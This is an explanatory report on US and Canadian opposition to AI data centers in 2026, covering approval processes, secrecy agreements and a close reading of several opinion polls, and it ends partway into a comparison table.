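# Polls and Protests Against AI Data Centers in the United States and Canada, June 2026

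## What AI data centers are and how opposition to them began

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data or run software for users elsewhere. Businesses have relied on them for decades, and the United States had more than 4,000 by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). The recent fights are mostly over a newer and much larger kind, the "hyperscale" data center, which companies build for cloud computing and generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or computer code). The National Association of Counties (NACo 2026) tells county officials that data centers often look like office buildings but have infrastructure needs closer to a factory's.

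AI needs computing power both to train a model and to run it. During training, thousands of specialized chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, often for months, and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers. Once people start using the model, every request requires more computation. The chips use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so operators put them in purpose-built halls with heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

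Better efficiency has not reduced total energy use. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But generating a video, or having an AI system work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. The number of users is also growing fast.

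A data center's size is usually measured by the power it uses, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. New York's 2026 order on hyperscale data centers sets the threshold at 50 MW, and many current proposals are several times that. One, Delta Forge 1, is under construction on 300 acres in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. Its first phase will use 300 MW, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

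In June 2026, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) put the biggest US technology companies' capital spending for the year at a record $725 billion, most of it for data centers. At the end of October, the analyst Charles Fitzgerald (2026) added up the companies' own guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* and got $720–740 billion: $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. The same sum in January was a little over $640 billion, so planned spending grew by roughly $80 billion while opposition was spreading. Microsoft lowered its figure slightly in October, but its finance chief attributed lower-than-expected spending to late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). These are company-wide totals, not broken down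 by country.

Electricity use is growing on a similar scale. The IEA estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of global demand. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. A 300 MW data center running at full power all year would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours, so the projected increase equals the use of roughly 177 such sites. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the agency put the 2030 figure a little higher, at 1,000 terawatt-hours. This demand is spread very unevenly, with a single site placing its full 300 MW load on a town like Boyce.

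### How a project gets approved

A data center developer in the United States needs land, zoning, environmental permits, a grid connection and usually a tax break, and different officials control each of them. The order of these steps varies, and several often happen at the same time.

Developers start by acquiring land, often in secret. In March 2025 three men offered Timothy Grosser, a family doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm, 35 times what he had paid in 1988. They would not name the buyer. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that they presented a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which would have barred Grosser from discussing the project in exchange for limited details that did not include the company's name. Grosser refused, but 18 of the 20 landowners who received offers signed purchase contracts, and the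 county's development director said the developer could build around him. Five months passed before officials said at a public meeting that the county was a candidate for a data center.

Public officials sign these agreements too. Kainz describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news outlet, reports that some agreements in the state also forbid officials to reveal that talks are happening or that an NDA exists.

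Developers give several reasons for secrecy. Land prices jump once a seller knows who is buying, a data center manager at Visa said at an industry conference covered by Bisnow, a real estate publication. Rivals could also learn a company's plans. Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, the developer in Boyce, told Michigan Public that he uses nondisclosure agreements mainly because his company is publicly traded and they keep officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. He conceded that the practice "just feels sneaky to people."

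In Boyce, Louisiana, state officials signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in December 2024, and members of the local development board signed theirs in January 2026. The board approved the deal on April 23 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents got to question the company at a heated town hall in June, when there was not much left to decide. Louisiana's economic development secretary says that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen". Yet officials in nearby West Feliciana Parish negotiated a $10 billion data center without one and posted the agreements online. Other companies might not have agreed to that, but the example suggests that the secretary's claim is too strong.

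Open records laws only partly help residents. Kentucky exempts records about a business's prospective location, and officials there denied requests from both a Mason County resident and NBC News. The UNC School of Government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Economic Development* (2026) explains that a local government in North Carolina cannot use a contract to withhold records that state law requires it to release. The same law, however, lets it withhold business-location records for a time. Legislators in several states have proposed banning data center NDAs, but a ban alone might not change much. WPR reported that officials in four of seven Wisconsin communities with major projects had signed NDAs, but the other three had also kept secrets.

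Residents have the most say over data centers through zoning, which determines what an owner may build on a piece of land. McElfish (2024), in a presentation for the Environmental Law Institute, describes three routes to zoning approval. If the local code already allows data centers in that zone, the developer can build "by right", which means staff check the plans against the rules and no special permit or legislative hearing is needed. If the code requires a special exception, or if the land needs rezoning, elected officials hold a public hearing first. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advises developers that large campuses typically need one of these discretionary approvals, and that a mistake in the public notice can expose the approval to a court challenge.

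Officials can also attach conditions at this stage, such as noise limits, wider setbacks from homes or studies of water use. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) say local zoning authority gives communities their best and sometimes only chance of meaningful influence, so the approval route affects how much say residents have. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, began requiring special exceptions for them in three industrial districts on March 18, 2025, according to a document from the Maryland General Assembly. The county let certain applications from before mid-February continue under the old rules.

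Environmental permits are more technical and harder for neighbors to use. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), an industry document, lists plans for stormwater, erosion and sewers, then state and federal permits, all before construction. Agencies usually take public comments on the larger permits, but residents first have to know what the project is. The head of the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy told Kainz that planning in Farmington, Minnesota, had gone on for six months before residents learned the project was a data center. The group sued another Minnesota city, North Mankato, arguing that state law required a more rigorous review.

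Connecting to the grid can be the slowest step. A data center can be running in two to three years, but power plants and transmission lines generally take longer, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The local utility studies whether its system can carry the new load and what it would have to build. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, opened proceedings on how regional grid operators handle such large loads, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Residents don't vote on connections, but they can take part in cases before the state commission that regulates utilities, and in some states, including Georgia, they elect its members.

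State legislatures, rather than the local boards that hold zoning hearings, grant most tax breaks for data centers. Forty states offer some subsidy, usually a sales tax exemption on equipment, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute that wants the subsidies repealed. The cost has far exceeded early estimates. Texas expected to give up $130 million but gave up more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025, Bloomberg Government reported, and Georgia's exemptions grew from $10 million in 2020 to $625 million.

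Whether data center tax exemptions are subsidies is disputed. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that data centers are getting ordinary treatment, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. That is a fair point about tax design, but it does not explain why the forecasts were so far off. Residents can contest the exemptions only by lobbying legislators or voting them out.

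### From zoning fights to a national issue

Given these steps, it is not surprising that opposition first showed up at zoning meetings. Neighbors organized against one project at a time, at the point where they could still stop it. The main dates up to May 2026 are these:

- Spring 2025: Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks opposition, counts at least 142 activist groups, according to OK Energy Today's *Study says $64 billion in Data Center projects have been opposed* (2025). In Virginia, where the fights are oldest, neighborhood groups have already formed a statewide coalition with the Sierra Club and others, as described in Route Fifty's *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide* (2025).
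- April to June 2025: the firm calls this quarter a turning point in Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, with more investment blocked or delayed in three months than in all its earlier records.
- August 2025: St. Charles, Missouri, bans data center construction for a year after residents defeat a 440-acre project whose main backer never identified itself. Kainz describes it as the first city in the country to do so.
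- November 2025: Democrats win two seats on Georgia's utility commission by more than 25 points each. Data centers and rising bills were central to the campaign, according to Axios' *Georgia emerges as a battleground over AI data centers* (2026).
- Winter 2025–26: the fight reaches statehouses. Legislators in at least 11 states propose restrictions or bans, by the count in Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026).
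- March 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to halt all data center construction until Congress passes AI safety legislation, the German broadcaster DW reported.
- April 2026: voters in Festus, Missouri, replace half of their eight-member city council amid anger over a project, according to WBUR (2026). Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoes what would have been the first statewide moratorium.
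- May 7, 2026: more than 350 residents attend a town board meeting in Lysander, New York, to oppose a 300 MW project. The board unanimously adopts a six-month moratorium, the Rockefeller Institute reported.

In *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone for the delays in its early counts oversimplifies, because power supply, regulation and market conditions also hold projects up. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Data center hate is snowballing*, and some groups formed in response to only a rumor. In Change Research's polls, voters' support for building data centers nationally fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026 (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026).

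The American opposition now ranges from neighborhood Facebook groups to Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the civil rights organization NAACP, which have backed a coalition of about 500 groups. Politicians do not divide neatly by party. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has called for limits, as Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* notes, while Maine's Governor Mills, a Democrat, vetoed a statewide moratorium. Towns and counties control zoning, while states control tax breaks, most utility regulation and how much power local governments have. President Trump has issued executive orders to speed approvals.

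In Canada the provinces matter more because they have constitutional authority over electricity generation and municipalities. A city council zones land under powers that its province granted and can change. British Columbia also owns its main electric utility, BC Hydro. The federal government mainly funds AI computing and promotes investment. People marching in Vancouver could therefore complain to city hall about a building, but they had to take complaints about its power supply to the provincial government in Victoria.

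## The Heatmap survey that found a sharp swing in nine months

In early June 2026 Heatmap News, an American energy and climate outlet, published a poll suggesting that most voters now object to data centers. The pollster Embold Research surveyed 4,118 registered voters across all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from May 15 to 28, texting them a link to an online questionnaire. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points.

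Respondents read a short explanation that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and artificial intelligence, then answered the question "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In May, 71% were opposed, including 55% strongly, and 21% were in favor, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Heatmap had asked the same question in August 2025 and February 2026, and asked it again in August 2026.

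| Survey | Support | Oppose | Neither | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 43% | 42% | 15% | +1 |
| February 2026 | 28% | 52% | 20% | −24 |
| May 2026 | 21% | 71% | 8% | −50 |
| August 2026 | 15% | 75% | 10% | −60 |

Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed, and "neither" is the remainder. The February figures come from Heatmap, which surveyed 2,091 voters that month, and the August 2026 figures come from AInauten's *What would it take to actually stop the data centers?* Some published numbers differ by a point. In February, Heatmap put the first survey at 44% to 42%, and later reports put February's opposition at 51%. With one small exception, these differences don't affect what follows.

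### How big the swing was

Heatmap's headline number, in a sentence quoted by Futurism, was a 49-point public swing against data centers in nine months. However, the published percentages show a 51-point swing, with net support falling from +1 to −50.

Rounding most likely explains the discrepancy. Each of the four percentages could be off by up to half a point, so the total could be off by up to two. The true swing could therefore be just over 49 points, but only if each rounding error lowered it by nearly half a point. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) gives the May opposition as 70%, so the exact figure may have been close to 70.5%. If support in the first survey was 44%, the swing would be 52 points, and rounding could not bring it down to 49. A discrepancy of two or three points doesn't matter much in a change this large.

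The more important problem is that readers can easily mistake a net swing for a fall in support. Thubron wrote in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* that public support had declined 49 points, which is impossible because it started at 43%. Support fell by 22 points and opposition rose by 29. The net figure adds the two together, so someone who switches from support to opposition counts twice.

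After the August 2026 survey, a different figure circulated, a 33-point rise in opposition alone over a full year, from 42% to 75%. Opinion had moved further against data centers since June, although the 33 points could be mistaken for a partial recovery from the 49 points reported then. On the net measure, the year's swing was 61 points. Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's founding executive editor, used the 33-point figure in August and described "a more than 40 point shift" on a Heatmap podcast in November.

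The table also suggests that many voters switched from support to opposition. Opposition rose by 29 points between August 2025 and May 2026, but only 15% of voters neither supported nor opposed a nearby data center at the start. If the survey is roughly right and its samples represent roughly the same population, at least 14 of those 29 points must have come from former supporters. By August 2026, that minimum had risen to 18 points. Justin Slaughter, an executive at the venture capital firm Paradigm, told his followers that he had never seen supporters converted all the way to opposition like this, Common Dreams reported.

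The swing seems to have happened in two stages. Up to February, support fell by 15 points while opposition rose by only 10, so more people ended up on neither side. Over the next three months, opposition rose by 19 points and the undecided group shrank from 20% to 8%. This pattern suggests that many people first lost enthusiasm for data centers and later decided against them, but each survey used a new sample, so individuals can't be tracked from one stage to the next. After May, opposition rose by only four more points, slightly more than sampling error could produce between surveys of these sizes.

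### Who moved

Opposition in May was at least 69% in every region, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. Futurism reported that 78% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 63% of Donald Trump's voters were opposed. Opposition was especially high among adults under 35, at 80% according to Gizmodo or 83% according to Futurism.

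These figures measure the level of opposition, and a group can be strongly opposed without having changed much. The best published evidence of a change within a party is for Republicans. In February their net support was −8 in cities and suburbs and −20 in rural areas, so the figure for the whole party was between the two. By August it was −43, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*. Republican net support therefore fell by between 23 and 35 points in six months, under a president who was promoting the construction. Republicans were still the least opposed group, with independents at −65 and Democrats at −75.

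Rural voters were at −63 in August, close to the −60 for the whole country. Emmet Penney, an energy researcher at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had suggested to Heatmap in February that any change stands out more in a rural place. That may help explain the early gap among Republicans, but it does not explain why opposition later became so widespread in cities and suburbs too.

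Small differences between groups deserve less weight than the national trend. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, which reports a separate survey, cautions that subgroup results are less precise because they are based on fewer people. Heatmap's 1.6-point margin of error applies to its whole May sample, not to subgroups such as rural Republicans.

### Electricity bills, AI and a national moratorium

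Embold also asked people whether they blamed each of about a dozen possible causes "a lot", "a little" or "not at all" for the rise in electricity prices. The share blaming new data centers a lot rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* says data centers were near the bottom of the list in the first survey, when overall demand for electricity got the most blame. By May they were at the top.

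The share of people blaming data centers for higher bills roughly doubled in every party. It reached 62% among Democrats, 45% among Republicans who do not identify with Trump's MAGA movement and 40% among those who do. The share fell with age, from 67% of people aged 18–34 to 44% of those over 65, who mostly blamed the aging grid. In the West, the share blaming the oil and gas industry was one percentage point higher than the share blaming data centers, and city residents were slightly more likely to blame the Trump administration, oil and gas, or the war in Iran. Data centers' actual effect on bills varies by region.

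Mike Greenfield, Embold's chief executive, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs". The survey is consistent with that, since opposition and blaming data centers for high energy bills rose together and are both highest among the young. But people who dislike data centers for some other reason may also be quicker to blame them for a high bill. The totals also limit how much of the opposition bills can explain. Even if everyone who blamed data centers a lot also opposed having one nearby, they would make up 53% of voters, and at least another 18%, a quarter of all opponents, were opposed without assigning that much blame.

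Sarah Hunt, who runs the right-leaning Rainey Center, told Heatmap that the public objects to paying for data centers through its power bills, not to data centers themselves. If so, making developers cover their full costs should win many people back. Meyer is less sure. He said in November that Heatmap's polling had found most Americans would refuse a payment in return for accepting a data center, and suggested that some see the offer as a bribe.

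Growing pessimism about AI is another possible reason for the swing. Meyer reported that in May, 45% of respondents were pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives and 55% about its effect on society. Men over 65 were the only group clearly optimistic about its effect on their own lives. The reports on the May survey give no earlier figures for these questions, so they can't show that growing pessimism caused the swing. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), on a separate survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that local opposition rose over four months while views of AI held steady.

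Majorities in both parties also supported a national moratorium, a temporary halt to new construction:

| Group | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66% | 19% |
| Independents | 58% | 21% |
| Republicans | 55% | 28% |

Across all voters, 40% strongly favored a temporary halt to data center construction. Women and younger people were more likely to support one, and support was almost 10 points higher among rural voters than among people in cities and suburbs. Respondents were as willing to stop construction nationally as in their own state. This counts against the idea that they only want data centers built elsewhere, although a temporary pause is also easy to agree to. Heatmap reported no earlier result, so these figures don't show whether support has changed.

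The Republican figure is the most surprising, because the idea came from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left. Heatmap found an example in very conservative Montgomery County, Missouri, where Google plans a $15 billion data center. The state's Republican governor and the White House had celebrated the project. Residents were already suing the county over an Amazon data center proposed across from the Google site, and Sabrina Cope, a local organizer, said her neighbors were "turning up their nose" at the White House's support.

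### How reliable the trend is

Embold Research's *Methodology* (2025), written for a different national survey, describes texting cell phone numbers listed on the voter file, a list of registered voters. Unlike an online panel, this method reaches people who never signed up to take surveys. The firm then weights the answers, counting some people more and others less so that the sample matches registered voters by age, gender, race, education, region and 2024 presidential vote. If it did this for every Heatmap survey, the swing can't simply be the result of more Harris voters replying in May.

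People choose whether to tap the survey link, and those who care about data centers may be more likely to finish. Weighting can give young women the right share of the sample, but it can't ensure that those who answered are no more interested in data centers than those who didn't. Embold calls its margin of error "modeled" because its surveys are not simple random samples. The 1.6-point margin is therefore a poor guide to this kind of error, and the true level of opposition in May could have been well below 71%. Heatmap's headlines also refer to "Americans", but Embold interviewed only registered voters.

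Repeating the same question is still useful, because a constant error cancels out when you compare surveys. If Embold's samples always overstated opposition by 10 points, the real figures would be 32%, 42%, 61% and 65%, and opposition would still have risen by 33 points in a year.

The trend would be wrong only if the error had grown, for example because opponents became keener to answer as the issue got more attention. Some of that is plausible, but for it to explain the whole swing, opponents would have had to become about three and a half times as likely as supporters to respond by May, assuming the two groups were equally likely to respond in August 2025. Surveys that recruit people differently have moved in the same direction, including Annenberg's and a tracking poll in Politico's *Poll* (2026), though both put opposition lower. It seems safe to conclude that opinion moved sharply,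 though the exact size of the move is less certain.

The question's wording is a strength. NationofChange reports that Heatmap kept it the same in all four surveys, and its introduction mentions the internet and apps that people use every day, which is hardly hostile. But "near where you live" is vague. One person may picture a building across the road and another a site on the far side of the county. Earlier questions can also affect answers, so someone who has just been thinking about high power bills may be less welcoming.

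The even split in August 2025 may not have reflected firm opinions. Change Research found that early that year most voters had heard little or nothing about data centers in their own communities, although awareness had grown by midyear. Opinions about an unfamiliar subject are easier to change. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centers there had very active opponents and few visible defenders, and that one-sided information moves opinion much more than a two-sided argument does.

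Heatmap also has a commercial interest in the subject. Heatmap Pro, the "energy intelligence platform" behind the survey, rates counties by their risk of opposition to projects and tracks local restrictions. Developers and investors are the obvious market for those ratings, but advocates also use Heatmap's data. In a June memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, the polling firm Global Strategy Group (*New Poll Results*, 2026) drew on the data and argued that voters would be more receptive to data centers running on wind and solar power. Dramatic results help sell a service like Heatmap Pro, but customers deciding where to build need accurate figures, and Heatmap published an even split when it found one. The commercial interest is a good reason to compare Heatmap's numbers with other polls, but not strong evidence that they are biased.

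In August, Meyer called the result a shift on a scale he would once have thought impossible, and in November he said he didn't necessarily expect the opposition to "hold up forever, although it could".

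## The Milltown Partners poll on where opponents live

In May 2026, while Embold was texting voters for Heatmap, the public affairs and communications firm Milltown Partners was running a larger poll on data centers. *Behind the Backlash* (2026), its report on the poll, came out on June 22. Press coverage led with the finding that only 8% of people who oppose data centers live near one. If that is right, developers who negotiate with the neighbors are not reaching most of their opponents.

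Milltown advises leading AI labs and technology startups, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. It surveyed 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and 20. It also interviewed extra people in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where companies are building data centers and where Milltown considered the upcoming elections important.

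The margin of error is 3 percentage points, which is wide for a poll of 6,872 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.2 points, and a random sample of about 1,070 would have a margin of 3 points. Milltown may have lost precision by giving the extra respondents less weight, or it may have quoted the margin for a smaller national sample.

On the main question, 38% of respondents would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, which is close to a tie given the margin of error of 3 points. In Heatmap's poll for the same month, 21% were in support and 71% were opposed. Sampling error can't explain the difference between the two polls.

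A moratorium on construction was more popular, with 49% in favor and 16% against, while 27% took neither side and 8% didn't know. So at least 15% of voters want a pause but don't oppose a data center near their own home. Axios suggests that many voters are wary of how fast and on what terms companies are building data centers, rather than opposed to data centers themselves.

Bove reported that energy bills were the most common complaint, cited by 67% of voters, while 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), in which the Canadian public affairs firm StrategyCorp summarizes the poll, adds water use at 57%, house prices at 55%, noise at 36% and appearance at 24%. If these are shares of all voters, at least a third of voters worry about energy bills but don't oppose a data center near home.

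### What the 8% figure measures

Milltown asked respondents whether they knew of a data center near their home. Axios reported that 8% of those who opposed data centers said they knew of one or more. Bove described this as the share of opponents who "actually live near one", but people could live near a data center without knowing it.

Bove also reports that 23% of all respondents thought there might be a data center near their home, including 8% who knew for sure. The share who were certain therefore appears to be the same among opponents as among voters in general, so the 8% figure for opponents may not distinguish them from other voters.

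Of every 1,000 respondents, about 340 were opponents, and 8% of them, or 27 people, knew of a data center nearby. Among all 1,000, 80 people did, which leaves 53 among the other 660, also 8%. If both published figures are right, opponents were as likely as everyone else to know of a data center nearby, and the headline would be just as true of supporters and undecided voters taken together.

However, according to StrategyCorp, supporters are almost four times as likely as opponents to have a data center in their community. If 8% of opponents have one, around 30% of supporters would too, or about 115 of the 380 supporters in every 1,000 voters. But only 80 of those 1,000 voters reportedly know of one, so the three figures can't all describe the same survey answer.

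One way to reconcile them is to assume that Milltown's comparison of supporters and opponents included people who only suspected that a data center was nearby. In that case, the opponents' 8% should be compared with the 23% for all respondents, and opponents really would stand out, because the other respondents would average about 31%. That average fits "almost four times" if undecided voters are about as likely as supporters to suspect that one is nearby.

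The 8% for all respondents and the fourfold ratio could also both be right and the 8% for opponents wrong, in which case the opponents' figure would be nearer 4%. A table of answers for supporters, opponents and undecided voters would show which figures are right, but Axios, Bove and StrategyCorp don't give one. The head count shows that the headline doesn't prove much by itself, but it doesn't show that opponents and supporters are equally exposed.

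Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because many people don't know where data centers are. Climate Power's *Data Center Survey Analysis* (2026), a poll of 2,070 registered voters that Global Strategy Group carried out in April, matched respondents to a list of counties with data centers. In counties that had one, 15% of voters thought the closest was in their community or immediate area, compared with 16% of all voters. Another 30% of voters in those counties placed the closest one elsewhere in the county, so more than half didn't know their county had one.

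Milltown's question may therefore have measured awareness of data centers more than proximity to them. People who follow technology or work in it are probably more likely both to recognize a data center and to approve of it. Supporters could then be much more likely than opponents to say they live near one, even if both groups lived equally close.

### Pew's measure of distance

The Pew Research Center avoided this problem by calculating the distances itself. Seets and Radde (2026) took the locations of more than 3,000 operating data centers from an industry database and reported in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* that 38% of Americans live within five miles of at least one. Another 4% live within five miles of a planned site but not an operating one.

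Pew also surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026. Those who lived near an existing or planned data center were about as likely as others to have heard at least a little about data centers. The two groups also had similar views on how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs. Seets and Radde concluded that living near a data center doesn't have much effect on public opinion.

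If that also holds for support and opposition, roughly 38% of opponents live within five miles of an operating data center, nearly five times the share in the headline. Milltown and Pew could both be right, but only Pew's figure measures where people live. Milltown counted people who know of a data center nearby.

Five miles is a broad definition of "near", though. A circle with that radius covers about 79 square miles, and most people inside it will never hear the cooling fans. Pew's comparison could miss strong feelings among the few who live next to a site, because people several miles away greatly outnumber them. It also doesn't distinguish modest urban data centers from huge new campuses. Pew asked about the effects of data centers, not whether people wanted one built, and it did so before much of the swing that Heatmap recorded.

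Virginia makes it hard to believe that opposition comes mainly from people who have never seen a data center, because many people there have lived with them for years. The state has 398 in operation, more than any other, and Amazon has built as close as 50 feet from houses in one Aldie neighborhood. Voters used to welcome the industry, but *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them* (Halper, Clement and colleagues) reports that the share who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community has fallen sharply to 35%.

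### A protest against AI or against the next building

Milltown argues that data centers have become a symbol. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes its conclusion that "the backlash against data centers is about more than data centers". Milltown found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did. Tom Brookes, a researcher at the firm, told Axios that AI was arriving when Americans already felt angry, insecure and pessimistic.

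Miquel Vila is lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which Spotlight PA (2026) describes as a project of the AI firm 10a Labs. He told Bove that some people now oppose data centers without living near one because "they see data centers as the embodiment of AI". "What they oppose is AI," he said, adding that they think stopping data centers is the way to stop it.

The group of opponents that Vila considers new may well exist, but his statement doesn't show how large it is. Milltown's comparison of predictors is better evidence. But if "living near one" really means "knowing of one", and few people know of one, it would be a poor predictor of opposition. Attitudes to AI could then predict opposition much better without being its main cause.

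A simpler rival explanation is that people object to what a company might build near them next. People who fight a proposed landfill usually don't live beside an existing one, and nobody concludes that they must really be objecting to something else. Milltown and Heatmap both asked about a data center near the respondent's home, so respondents with none nearby had to imagine one, and they could oppose it for entirely local reasons. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) and the blogger Andy Masley both put more weight on the buildings' expected effects than Vila does.

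Planned construction gives people some reason to worry about the next data center. Seets and Radde found that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of the more than 1,500 planned ones are in rural areas. They also found that 39% of the planned sites are in counties that have none today. Many rural opponents could truthfully tell a pollster that they know of no data center near home even while a developer is buying land nearby.

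Climate Power allows a rough test of this because it also separated counties where a data center is planned and counties where residents or officials have already fought over one. The groups overlap, since a county can have both an existing data center and a planned one.

| Voters | Support one in their community | Oppose | Have heard "a lot" about data centers in their community |
|---|---|---|---|
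| All voters | 35% | 44% | 13% |
| Counties with a data center | 36% | 45% | 14% |
| Counties with one planned | 37% | 46% | 16% |
| Suburban and urban areas with a contested project | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| Rural areas with a contested project | 26% | 55% | 27% |

A planned data center makes almost no difference to the result, but this is weak evidence against the rival reading because a plan can't worry people who don't know about it. In counties with an upcoming project, only 25% of voters thought one was planned in their immediate area, compared with 20% of all voters. This low awareness is not surprising, since developers and officials often keep projects secret.

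Opposition is clearly higher only in rural areas with a contested project, where people have also heard the most. The 11-point difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce, even with only 272 respondents in that group. It doesn't prove that the projects turned people against data centers, since Global Strategy Group counted a county as contested partly because opposition had already appeared there. Local threat alone also doesn't easily explain the pattern, because opposition isn't similarly higher in contested suburbs and cities.

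Still, the 8% figure gives little support to either side, because it would be the same whether distant opponents feared AI, higher power bills or a data center that hasn't been built yet. The better evidence from Pew and Climate Power suggests that living near an operating data center has little to do with a person's opinion, while a known dispute in a rural area may have quite a lot to do with it.

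### The messages Milltown tested

Milltown also tested arguments and promises that developers could use. The most effective argument was that new data centers could save families money through local taxes, commitments to hold down utility costs and investment in energy infrastructure. This affordability argument raised support by 11.4 points, according to StrategyCorp, more than arguments about the benefits of AI, the local economy or international competition.

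Respondents also judged specific pledges:

| Pledge | Found it convincing |
|---|---|
| Pay 100% of the project's energy and infrastructure costs | 60% |
| Use less power at times of peak demand | 56% |
| Improve local roads, water systems and other infrastructure | 54% |
| Cover any increase in household electricity bills | 49% |
| Fund local schools, food banks and libraries | 49% |
| Provide free training and apprenticeships | 48% |
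| Buy renewable energy to match the electricity used | 41% |

On water, people found engineering solutions more convincing than comparisons. Cooling with reclaimed wastewater convinced 64%, and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid, convinced 61%. Telling voters that data centers use less water than 1% of irrigated corn convinced 45%, and a comparison with half a golf course convinced 44%. Comparing an hour on a PlayStation with 200 AI prompts convinced the fewest, at 27%. StrategyCorp thinks voters hear such comparisons as attempts to change the subject.

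Milltown tested arguments for AI itself by asking people to pick the most and least convincing. Earlier cancer detection and better treatment came first, with 46% choosing it as the most convincing and 7% as the least. Faster scientific work was the most convincing to 24%. Economic growth was the most convincing to 11% and the least convincing to 24%. These percentages aren't comparable with those for the pledges, because here people had to choose among the arguments.

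A convincing pledge doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Some of the 60% who liked the promise to pay all costs were presumably already among the 38% who would support a data center near home. Unlike people at a public hearing, respondents also read the promises without a neighbor or a rival campaign explaining why the company might break them. Milltown sells communications advice, and StrategyCorp does similar work for Canadian developers, so both have an interest in the idea that better messages can overcome local opposition.

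The results also don't fit Vila's view well. If people opposed data centers mainly to stop AI, a promise about household bills shouldn't persuade them more than an argument about AI's benefits. Milltown's broader account, which includes economic fairness as well as AI, fits better, because a company that covers its own costs addresses a complaint about fairness. But the results are just as consistent with voters simply not wanting a higher electricity bill.

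## Why the polls disagree, and whether people object to AI or to the buildings

In May 2026, Milltown found that 34% of voters opposed a data center near home, while Heatmap found 71%. Most other polls that year were closer to Heatmap's. When Gallup first asked about data centers in March, 71% of adults were opposed, according to Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found 57% opposed and only 14% okay with a data center near them, as reported by Reuters on BOE Report (2026). The University of Virginia found 65% opposed in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 61%.

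Pew's questions were different. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether data centers are good or bad for various things. In the summer, it repeated those questions and also asked how comfortable people would be with a new data center in their area (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*). Quotation marks in the table show pollsters' exact words.

| Poll and dates (2026) | Sample and method | Question | Result |
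|---|---|---|---|
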